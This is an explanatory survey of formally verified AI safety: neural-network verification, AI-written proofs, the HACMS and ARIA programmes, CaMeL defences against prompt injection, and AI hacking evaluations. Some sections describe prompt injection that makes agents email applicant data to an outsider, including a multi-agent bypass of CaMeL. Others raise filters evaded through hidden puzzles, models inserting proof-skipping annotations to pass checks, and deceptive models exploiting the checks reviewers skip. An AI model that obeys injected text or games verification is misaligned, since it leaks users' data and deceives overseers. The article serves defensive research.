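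Even a small gap at Level 8 can be dangerous. If one input in a million remains unchecked, an attacker may search for it and find it. Level 9 has no such gap within the model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it sufficient for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the small program that checks the proof. The scale compares methods only for the same property. For example, a Level 9 proof that a chatbot never returns a blank page is worth less than a Level 3 test of whether it helps people to make weapons.

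### The network, its output and its wrapper

"Proving that an AI is safe" can mean three different things. Suppose the operator of an electricity grid asks a frontier model to write its control software.

- A proof about the *network* would show that the model writes safe software in response to every request the operator might make.
- A proof about the *output* would show that one particular piece of software is safe.
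- A proof about the *wrapper* would show that the grid runs only software with an accepted proof, whatever the model writes, and that the model cannot affect the grid in any other way.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows all three, but a proof about one output covers only that output. The same model might later write unsafe software or put something harmful in an email to an engineer.

A guarantee for a whole frontier model therefore needs either a proof about the network or a proof about the wrapper together with proofs about whatever the wrapper lets through. The gatekeeper workflow and designs with a backup controller take the second approach. The wrapper is an ordinary program that engineers can keep small, and it runs on ordinary hardware. It is harder to show that the model has no other way to act. For example, if engineers read the model's comments on its code, those comments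 are also outputs, and no proof covers their effect on the reader.

Developers can sometimes replace the network with conventional software. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using AI to write the software, or using interpretability tools to extract the algorithm that a network has learned and turn it into code. Engineers would then verify and deploy the code. This makes sense for a controller, but nobody knows how to turn a large language model into readable code.

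### Verifying a network

Tools that verify networks mostly work by *bound propagation*. They start with the range of allowed inputs and calculate, layer by layer, what range of values each neuron can produce. A very small network shows how this works and where it goes wrong. It has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and computes

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose the specification requires that *y* never exceed 1.5. Each of the two neurons produces a value between 0 and 1, so the simplest form of bound propagation gives a range of 0 to 2 for *y*. This range is too loose to show whether the specification is met, because it leaves out the connection between the neurons, which is that *x* cannot be both positive and negative.

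*Branch and bound* solves this by splitting the range. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first neuron produces 0 and the second at most 1, so *y* is at most 1. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the roles are reversed and *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. If either case had remained unclear, the tool would have split it again.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Over this range, ReLU(*x*) is never above the straight line (1 + *x*)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is never above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1. In larger networks, straight lines also overestimate, so the best tools use both techniques. But each split can double the number of cases. If 50 neurons could each be on or off, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion.

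Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far such tools have come. The main track had 3,373 cases, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks included these:

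| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | All variants of a sentence within a certain region get the same label |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice is appropriate throughout a range of flight situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label of an image stays the same when every pixel changes slightly |
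| Predictor of power flows in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | Its predictions break the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change |

The vision transformers are the most similar to today's language models, which also use the transformer architecture. The team that supplied them had to simplify them to make verification feasible. These models have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model with around 120 billion parameters, is more than a million times larger than they are and nearly 900 times the size of VGG-16.

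The proofs are limited by the properties they cover as well as by the size of the networks. Most of the properties concern *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular input leave the answer unchanged. This is useful for a camera, but a chatbot that gives the same dangerous answer to slightly different questions is also robust. The sentence filter comes closest to chatbot safety, since one version deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small verified network classifies the list. The proof does not cover the language model, so a harmful sentence could still get through if the model turns it into unexpected numbers.

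Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One benchmark used image classifiers trained for provable robustness. One of them labelled 57% of test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 35% as both correct and robust to changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. With a limit of 2/255, the figures for the same architecture were 84% and 66%.

The verifiers can be wrong too. One tool gave 955 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, another gave 94, and even the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues aim eventually to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. Until then, users have to trust thousands of lines of verification code, a need that proof certificates are meant to remove. This matters more now that AI can write verifiers. Two people built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding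 tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 cases, 56 fewer than the winner, and does not appear in the list of incorrect results.

### Small networks as proofs

A neural network can also serve as a proof. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses tiny networks to prove properties of computer circuits. One circuit controls a buffer that repeatedly fills with seven packets and empties. The specification requires the buffer to become full again and again, forever. A network proves this if it computes a score that is never negative and drops by at least one in every clock cycle in which the buffer isn't full. The number of cycles until the buffer is next full is one such score. Because the score cannot keep falling forever, the buffer must eventually fill again.

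For more complicated circuits, a network learns the score from random runs of the circuit. A conventional solver then checks the required conditions for every possible state. Any violation is added to the training data, as in the search for controller certificates. With hidden layers of only eight and five neurons, the method solved 180 of 194 tasks within five hours each, compared with 156 for the best commercial tool and 117 for the better of two academic ones.

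The method failed on all ten tasks for a video controller because training got stuck. Checking the score also took longer than learning it in 97% of the tasks. Giacobbe and colleagues still regard checking a certificate as much simpler than solving the original problem directly, and their results support that.

These results are impressive for hardware, where the designer's code exactly describes the circuit's logic. For physical systems that change continuously under random disturbances, learned certificates still work only in few dimensions. *Training with Hard Constraints* reports that its strict guarantees are practical only up to about five dimensions. A second method in the paper handles at least ten, but its guarantees are based on samples, so the certificate's conditions probably hold in nearly all states but may fail in a small set of them.

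### Building a large proof from small ones

The obvious way to verify a large system is to divide it into parts. If a verifier needs 100 grid points along each dimension, checking ten two-dimensional components separately takes 100,000 points in total, while checking them together as one 20-dimensional system takes 10⁴⁰.

In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to a simulated agent that has to cross a floor of nine rooms without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs its movements. Their earlier method, which learns one controller and one certificate for the whole journey, produced no guarantee. They then divided the journey into legs between the centres of rooms and trained a separate controller, with its own certificate, for each leg.

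This worked, but the combined guarantee is weak. The route they found has three legs, with proved success probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying these gives a lower bound of about 33% on the chance of completing the whole journey. To keep the total risk below one in 10,000, as in Dalrymple's sample specification, each leg could fail at most about once in 30,000 attempts.

Žikelić and colleagues also got a better bound from the same certificate. In their earlier work, the danger score starts at 1 or less and has to reach some high value *λ* before the agent can hit a wall, which limits the risk to 1/*λ*. But the agent moves only a short distance at each step, so the score takes at least *N* steps to reach *λ*. If the expected score shrinks by a factor *γ* at every step, the risk is at most *γ*ᴺ/*λ*. With *λ* = 100, *γ* = 0.99 and *N* = 200, this lowers the bound from 1% to about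 0.13%.

Components that run at the same time are harder to analyse separately than those that run one after another, because each one affects the others. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* gives each component a contract, which is a guarantee about its behaviour that holds as long as its surroundings behave in a certain way. Suppose a power station keeps the grid's frequency within limits provided that demand changes by at most 50 megawatts a minute, and a large battery changes its demand by at most 40 megawatts a minute provided that the frequency is within limits. If nothing else draws power, each component's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption.

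The two contracts can rely on each other without circular reasoning as long as the system starts in a safe state and what each component does next depends only on the current state. Both contracts hold at the start, so both assumptions are true for the next step, and the same argument applies to each step after that.

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives a general version of this rule. When a component is in a safe state, its output must meet its guarantee, and any input that meets its assumption must lead to another safe state. The components must also be wired so that their guarantees, combined with any assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption. If these conditions hold, the combined system is certified too and can serve as a component of a larger one. The rule covers digital machines, systems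 with random transitions and systems that follow differential equations. The paper, which ARIA funded, is purely theoretical and leaves practical tools to future work.

Engineers can use a similar division to prove that a machine controlled by a neural network is safe. They first prove that the network has some property *ψ*, and then that the machine is safe with *any* controller that has *ψ*. A network verifier can do the first proof, and a proof assistant can do the second without handling the network's thousands of parameters. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) develops tools for this approach and identifies only one earlier attempt to use it.

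None of this makes a frontier model itself much easier to verify. Engineers can describe the separate jobs of a power station and a battery, but nobody knows what one layer of a language model should guarantee to the next.

### Programs and proofs written by AI

Verifying what an AI writes is far more promising. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can write a program and prove that it meets a given formal specification. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", which involves no proof. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, which automates much of the proof, 44% in Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the model must write more of the proof. On the narrower task of pure verification in Dafny,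 the best result rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

Later results look worse at first sight:

- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, set the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny.
- In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), 31.4% of 2,727 functions written in C by language models passed verification. The rate was 39.9% when the models received the intended behaviour as a formal specification, and 24.6% when they received it in ordinary language.
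- *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites a set of 189 tasks in Lean on which OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code 72.6% of the time but completed only 4.9% of the proofs.
- In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), the open-weight model Gemma 4-31B reached 90.91% on a small set of Dafny problems when it received a formal outline of each program and could revise its work after error messages.

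These figures come from different tasks, several of them much harder, so they don't show a decline. They also don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do, since o3 and the Gemini models tested are older. The only direct comparison over time is the rise from 68% to 96%. Across the results, models do better with a precise specification, a language with good automation, and a checker whose error messages they can use.

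A high pass rate can mislead if the proofs establish nothing useful, a problem that *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) deals with. Dafny, for example, has annotations that make it accept a statement as an axiom or skip verifying part of a program. A model rewarded for passing could learn to insert them. A gatekeeper can ban such annotations with a simple search, but a specification that requires too little is harder to catch.

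Language models can also write the certificates for physical controllers. *LLM2Cert* (2026) checks these certificates with automatic solvers or Lean, so an error by the model leads to a rejected certificate rather than a false guarantee.

The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues proposed automating proofs more cautiously, by training an AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. The AI would then learn little about the outside world and have few opportunities to seek power. One model would translate statements from the literature into formal language, and another would try to prove them. A translation would count as correct, and become training data, if it could be proved and was as useful in other proofs as the original statement. General-purpose models now do much of this work, so the case for trusting their proofs depends on the checker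 rather than on limiting what the prover knows about the world.

Finding and checking a long proof need no longer be the main obstacle, even on very hard problems in pure mathematics. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, until then a major open problem in topology, and that the main result has a proof in Lean. Two days earlier, Anthropic had posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

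In physical safety, unlike in mathematics, proving the theorem is only part of the goal. Mathematicians had stated the Poincaré problem precisely long before anyone solved it, and all they wanted was a correct proof of that statement. A grid operator wants the lights to stay on. If the model of the grid has the wrong failure rate for a transformer, someone has to measure the real rate, because better proof search won't correct the error.

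Engineers can change a design to make it easier to prove safe, whereas mathematicians can't change a conjecture to make it easier to prove. If an AI can't prove that a controller it wrote is safe, it can write a simpler one and try again. This favours proofs about an AI's outputs, such as the controller, over proofs about existing neural networks, which nobody designed to be easy to verify.

### Answers that come with a proof

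*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from programs to individual answers. A model's accuracy is normally measured as an average, so even if a model is right 99% of the time, a user can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong. The paper proposes *self-proving models*, which answer a question and then prove to a separate verification program that the answer is correct. The program may send the model several queries before accepting or rejecting the proof, an exchange called an *interactive proof*.

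Suppose a model reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. It adds that

7 · 462 − 3 · 1,071 = 21

The verifier confirms that 21 divides both numbers, then checks the equation. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 21. So no common divisor can be larger than 21, and the answer is correct regardless of how the model found it.

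Slides for an MIT course set out two conditions that the verification program has to meet. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can always get a correct answer accepted. *Soundness* means that no prover, however deceptive, can get a wrong answer accepted with a probability above some small *δ*. Soundness applies to every input and depends only on the verification program, so it holds even if the model is malicious.

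Training affects only how often the model proves its correct answers. Developers can train it to imitate successful exchanges with the verifier, or reward it whenever the verifier accepts. According to Papernotes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a summary of the research, a model trained on annotated exchanges could prove 96% of its answers about greatest common divisors. A user would get no certified answer for the other 4%, which is much better than getting a wrong one.

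The method needs a verification program that can recognise a correct answer, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that people have to write this program by hand. They can do so for checking divisors and, with a formal specification, software, but nobody can write one for "Is this medical advice harmless?" The paper instead studies verifiers that are trained networks, which can handle more kinds of questions but give less certainty. It also mentions research that proves facts about a network from an understanding of its inner workings. This approach gives stronger guarantees but doesn't yet scale to the models in the paper's experiments.

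A person could ask the questions instead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies this case and notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. A tired reviewer who skips one check in twenty doesn't meet that assumption, and a deceptive model might learn which checks people tend to skip.

### Three theorems about limits

Critics who argue that verifying AI is impossible sometimes cite mathematical results that are valid but too narrow to support that conclusion.

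The basic task of network verification is to decide whether any permitted input leads to a certain kind of output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this task remains NP-complete even for networks with just one layer, and an extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows the same for networks that use only ReLU. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check but, most computer scientists believe, not always quick to find.

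One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates the reason by turning logical puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables into small networks. Each network can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore also solve all such puzzles quickly.

If the common belief is right, the theorem rules out a method that verifies every network quickly. It leaves open verifying many useful networks, as α,β-CROWN did in most of the competition's cases, and training networks to be easy to verify. The theorem also matters for proof certificates. An input that makes a network fail is a short certificate that the network is unsafe, but there may be no short certificate that a network is safe. Most experts expect that for some safe networks, every proof of safety is impractically long. If they are right, even the best AI could not supply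 a certificate for those networks that a small checker could confirm in reasonable time.

*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, is about properties of what a program does, such as never printing a certain word. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for *every* program whether it has the property. This rules out a universal verifier that accepts all safe programs and rejects all unsafe ones.

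A gatekeeper doesn't need to judge every program correctly. It can accept programs that come with a valid proof and reject all others, including some that are safe. If developers write programs with verification in mind, they may lose very little. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a fixed network with inputs of limited size, because a computer could in principle try every input, though in practice there are far too many to try. An AI agent that runs in a loop and can store unlimited notes is closer to the general programs that the theorem covers.

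The most recent result concerns filters, which many developers place around their models to block harmful prompts and answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that filters without access to the model's internal workings face serious computational barriers. For instance, a user might hide a forbidden request in a puzzle that a powerful model has time to solve but a fast filter does not, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The paper concludes that developers cannot achieve alignment by leaving judgement to a filter outside the model.

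This is a problem for anyone who wants a wrapper around a chatbot that needs little computation, lets ordinary conversation through and catches everything harmful. A gatekeeper blocks whatever lacks a proof of safety, so it doesn't have to recognise danger in a message, and it blocks a message with hidden content like any other unproved message. However, the wrapped model can do only what someone has specified. It can submit a grid controller with a certificate that the controller meets its specification. But a reply to a person who asks for advice about an illness has no specification to meet, so the gatekeeper would have to block the reply or let it through without a guarantee.

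## What has been built, and why did the largest programme change course?

Engineers put formally verified wrappers around untrusted software long before anyone wanted to do so with a language model. In the 2010s, DARPA paid researchers to try this on aircraft and had professional hackers attack the results. ARIA cites those tests as its main evidence that proved guarantees can hold when someone attacks a finished machine. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with a broader aim, but by 2026 it had shifted towards the kind of security work that DARPA had funded.

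### A kernel, a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA's project relied heavily on seL4. The kernel of an operating system controls memory and which programs may communicate, so one bug in it can expose everything else on the machine. seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel designed to be as small as possible. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, counts 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and leaves out the assembly and the code that starts the machine.

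The central theorem is that the C code always does what its formal specification requires. This rules out whole families of bugs, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory and may let an attacker take control. Klein, Andronick and colleagues also proved, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, that the binary code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated it. Further theorems show that the kernel enforces its access rules and can keep two programs from interfering with each other.

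Trustworthy Systems puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, including the design and a lot of new research. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, list 22: two to design and write the kernel, 11 to prove it correct and nine to improve the proof tools. At 25 person-years for 7,500 lines, a million lines would take more than 3,000 person-years. Some of that research would not need repeating, but proofs about large systems have tended to be disproportionately hard. The finished kernel is fast, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a standard message between programs, compared with 206 for an unverified competitor.

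At the start of HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a red team of penetration testers spent six weeks with the documents and source code of several vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They took over a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator and crashed the operator's computer.

The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software, ending up with about 80,000 lines of what they call high-assurance code. They proved that the software never misuses memory, that it drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that every valid message reaching the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motors. These properties are much weaker than the full correctness of seL4, which is presumably why the researchers could prove them for so much more code. The red team had another six weeks and failed to break in.

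A harder test followed, which resembles the problem of containing an untrusted AI. The researchers added a camera program that ran on unverified Linux, and used seL4 to separate it from the software that talks to the ground station. They then gave the red team full control of the Linux side, as if an attacker had already broken in. After six weeks, the team had not escaped from its compartment or disturbed the flight of either the quadcopter or a Boeing helicopter large enough for two pilots. In one test, the team attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying.

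The proofs assumed that the hardware was correct, and the rules of the test excluded physical access. A jammed radio link could still have stopped messages from arriving, and someone with a stolen credential could have sent valid ones. The theorems about messages also didn't establish that the aircraft would fly safely, since a quadcopter that obeys its operator can still hit a tree. In the last phase, the researchers came closer to a guarantee about physical behaviour by adding a monitor that overrides the other software if the vehicle is about to leave a permitted area. The monitor worked even after someone playing a saboteur on the maintenance crew had loaded malware.

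CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, shows how such assumptions can fail. The programming-language researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unproved part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. Regehr's group used about six years of processor time to look for wrong translations by the verified part and found none, but they found bugs in the same stage of every other compiler they tested.

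Fisher and colleagues conclude that engineers should write a program and its proof together, because it is harder to verify something that already exists, and that they should verify only the parts on which everything else depends. Both lessons carry over to AI. A trained frontier model is an extreme case of a system that already exists, so it belongs with the unverified components, as Linux did in HACMS.

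### What ARIA set out to show

The £59m Safeguarded AI programme got under way in mid-2024 with a more ambitious goal than resisting hackers. ARIA wanted AI systems that could run important physical systems with a proved bound on the harm they cause. It divided the work into three technical areas:

- *Scaffolding* would provide the languages and software for writing world models, specifications and certificates, and for checking them.
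- *Machine learning* would adapt frontier models to carry out the gatekeeper workflow with those tools. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* offered a single grant of £18m for this.
- *Applications* would try the result on real problems, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or designing a clinical trial.

ARIA (2025) estimated that full deployment in a suitable field would be worth billions of pounds, and hoped that one convincing demonstration would lead others to copy it. The demonstrations were also meant as evidence for version (b) of the milestone, in which superhuman AI runs only inside systems with proved bounds. If a grid operator could get most of the benefit of advanced AI through a gatekeeper, it would be easier to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only in this way.

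### Three changes of plan

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning stage in November 2025, shortly before applications for the £18m closed, and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think he would probably fund none of the applicants, because ordinary commercial models would soon acquire many of the skills the winning team was supposed to develop. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop at once, and they did.

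That decision rested on a forecast that part of the plan would become easier. Recent results in mathematics show that the forecast has held up very well for proof-writing. There is less evidence about the other skills the workflow needs, such as building an accurate model of a grid or finding out how much risk the people who depend on it accept.

In 2026, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of physical applications, for a different reason. It explains on the programme's page that the demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. This assumed that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, and ARIA concluded that progress in frontier AI had disproved this. Existing pilots could run to their scheduled end, and a few might be extended.

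Around the same time, Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. Her second *Safeguarded AI* thesis, from May 2026, adds the third change, which is that the programme no longer counts on a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers. The thesis does not explain why she thinks such an agreement has become less likely.

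The first of these changes concerns feasibility and is good news for the agenda, because some of the necessary technology is arriving without public money. The other two concern what companies and governments are willing to do. ARIA does not cite a technical failure, such as a grid controller that nobody could certify, for any of the three. But cancelling the second round of applications also removed the experiments most likely to reveal such a failure or to show that the method works. The programme's retreat from version (b) is therefore weak evidence that the full workflow is infeasible, but stronger evidence that it will not be adopted in time, because the decision came from people who had good reason to hope otherwise.

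### Tools for fleets of agents

Ammann's thesis starts from the problem that AI agents write software far faster than people can check it. She cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers two to 17 weeks. She proposes an open-source toolkit to let many AI agents produce verified software and models in parallel while a small group of people directs them.

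The planned system would centre on a kind of database for models, specifications and proofs. Existing proof assistants mostly work with text files, which suits human authors. Here, each agent would have its own copy of a structured model and could try out changes without waiting for the others. Suppose one agent raises the permitted load on a power line while another relies on the old limit to prove that the line will not overheat. When the system merges their work, it should identify the requirement that the new limit breaks, whereas an ordinary version-control program would only report that two lines of text differ. The database could require a proof before accepting some changes, so that every theorem it stores is true as long as the proof checker and its axioms are sound.

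Ammann also wants software that shows people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in the specifications they audit. This part of the plan depends more on the AI's character than the proof search does, because a hostile AI helping to write a specification could leave something out. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

The toolkit's theory teams are supposed to produce one common, dissertation-length definition of its languages. Ammann compares this goal to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use. She wants a single foundation for systems that combine software, physical motion, chance and Knightian uncertainty. Engineers today use a separate formalism for each.

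### Results so far

Published results from the programme are mostly mathematical, such as Capucci and Myers's rule for combining certified components. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists as active several projects that are more applied. SAINT, at Oxford, aims to certify AI agents that act in the world. ULTIMATE, at York, is a framework for modelling and verifying systems that behave partly at random. At Birmingham, Mirco Giacobbe leads a project on supermartingale certificates for specifications about the order of events over time. This would extend the reserve example to requirements such as "after every alarm, the valve eventually closes". ARIA describes the projects' aims but gives no performance figures.

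The best-described pilot, SAILS, concerns the supply of medicines. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, and looked for the most promising uses of AI with guarantees. The team is now working with companies to build and test products. ARIA reports no proved bound, cost saving or improvement in delivery times from the pilot. Interviews and models are a sensible start, but they don't show that an AI controller with a certificate beats current practice, which was the difficult part of the original plan. In May 2026, Ammann still described demonstrations on important systems as work to be done before the programme ends in late 2027.

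The new cybersecurity work is at an even earlier stage. In May 2026, ARIA published a £20m call for proposals to fund three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, at roughly £2.5m to £3.5m per team. The first teams were due to start on 1 September. In early December, ARIA was still promising on its funding page to announce them "in the coming months".

The plan does specify how the software will be tested. Each team will work in eight-week cycles. It will build and verify a component for six weeks, then an independent red team will attack it for one week, and both sides' findings will help to choose the next target. The attackers can watch the work from the start and will have AI assistance, but they must deal with several teams at once and get only one week for each attack, compared with six weeks for the HACMS red team. ARIA wants the attacks to expose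 incomplete specifications and assumptions that fail in use. Teams must also publish their specifications and proofs, which lets outsiders look for gaps.

One of ARIA's suggested targets is a verified program to manage WireGuard links, the encrypted connections that many organisations use to join their computers over the internet. The proof would show that only authorised devices can learn about and reach the machines that the organisation's policy allows, including after someone changes a key or withdraws a device's access. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that devices have received the right identities. If an administrator mistakenly registered an attacker's laptop as an employee's, the program would let the attacker in and the proof would still hold.

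### A guarantee for agents that read email

Some guarantees work with today's language models, though they make the systems that use them less useful. They protect against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Suppose someone asks an agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of a database of job applicants. One applicant has written in the database that the agent should also email everything to an outside address, and an agent that reads this may obey it.

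Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, but training offers no guarantee. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead restricts what the agent can do. It uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "read the database, have it summarised, send the result to Julie". The second reads the database and writes the summary, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Because the first model never receives the applicant's text, that text cannot add an email to the program.

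Security researchers call this property *control-flow integrity*. The agent can take only actions the plan allows, and only trusted information can shape the plan. The plan may contain choices, and hostile text may affect which one the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one. The guarantee does not require a model of the outside world, or require either language model to behave well when it reads hostile text. This is close to a proof about a wrapper. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that nobody had formally verified CaMeL's interpreter, so the guarantee rested on an argument about the design and on tests.

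Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel jobs. They also note that CaMeL trusts the user's own request, which an attacker may have talked the user into pasting, and that secrets can leak indirectly. For example, if a program contacts a website as many times as the value of a digit in a secret code, anyone who can count the visits learns the digit.

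Hostile text can also do damage without changing the plan. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the plan is to read the account number and send the money. If the invoice is forged and lists a criminal's account number, the agent follows the same plan and pays the criminal. CaMeL can attach security policies to each tool to prevent this, for example by allowing payments only to known accounts. But someone has to write these policies, and a strict one also blocks the first payment to an honest supplier.

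*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic problem when agents work together. In its test, three agents, each protected by CaMeL, shared the job-applicant task. One read the database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The coordinator never read the summary, but it pasted it into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, obeyed the hidden command and emailed the applicants' data to the outside address. The system as a whole had no guarantee, even though each agent's own guarantee still held.

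They prove that this problem arises in any hierarchy of at least two agents where some tool returns untrusted data and the agents can follow ordinary instructions, such as using the result of one tool in a call to the next. In every such hierarchy, some user request will let untrusted data shape another agent's plan, because an agent can read the data and include it in its next instruction to another agent. In the terms of assume-guarantee reasoning, each agent assumed that its instructions were trustworthy, but no other agent guaranteed it.

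The repair gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and has the interpreter reject any instruction that contains data from a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five language models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the two channels. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 may have resisted only these particular attacks, since attackers who adapt to the model have beaten every frontier model they tried.

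No successes in 949 attempts shows, by itself, only that the success rate is below about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. A much lower rate would still be enough for an attacker who can send a million emails. The argument about the two channels gives a reason to expect a lower rate, because it also applies to attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided that the interpreter works as intended.

The researchers measured the loss in performance on 112 industrial maintenance and data tasks. Using CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Much of the loss comes from having to write the whole plan before seeing what the tools return, which stronger models do better. If the trend continues, the loss should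 keep shrinking. But the guarantee will still cover only which actions an agent can take, not whether the summary Julie receives is true or whether sending it is wise.

### The case for verified infrastructure

ARIA's argument for turning to cybersecurity is that a defender has to secure every entrance to a network, while an intruder needs only one, and AI is making it much easier to find one. In its call for proposals, ARIA mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders may not be able to keep up by fixing such bugs one at a time, but a proof that a program can do only what its specification permits would rule out whole classes of them at once.

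New evidence about the attackers came in December 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In April, AISI had reported that a model could complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke through in every run they completed, without human help, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

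According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the model because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make it refuse such work, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave it a head start. Even so, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

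In another evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result if that network, though better protected than earlier test networks, was not fully hardened in Irregular's sense. If so, these models may not yet be able to breach well-defended systems, but most organisations do not have such systems.

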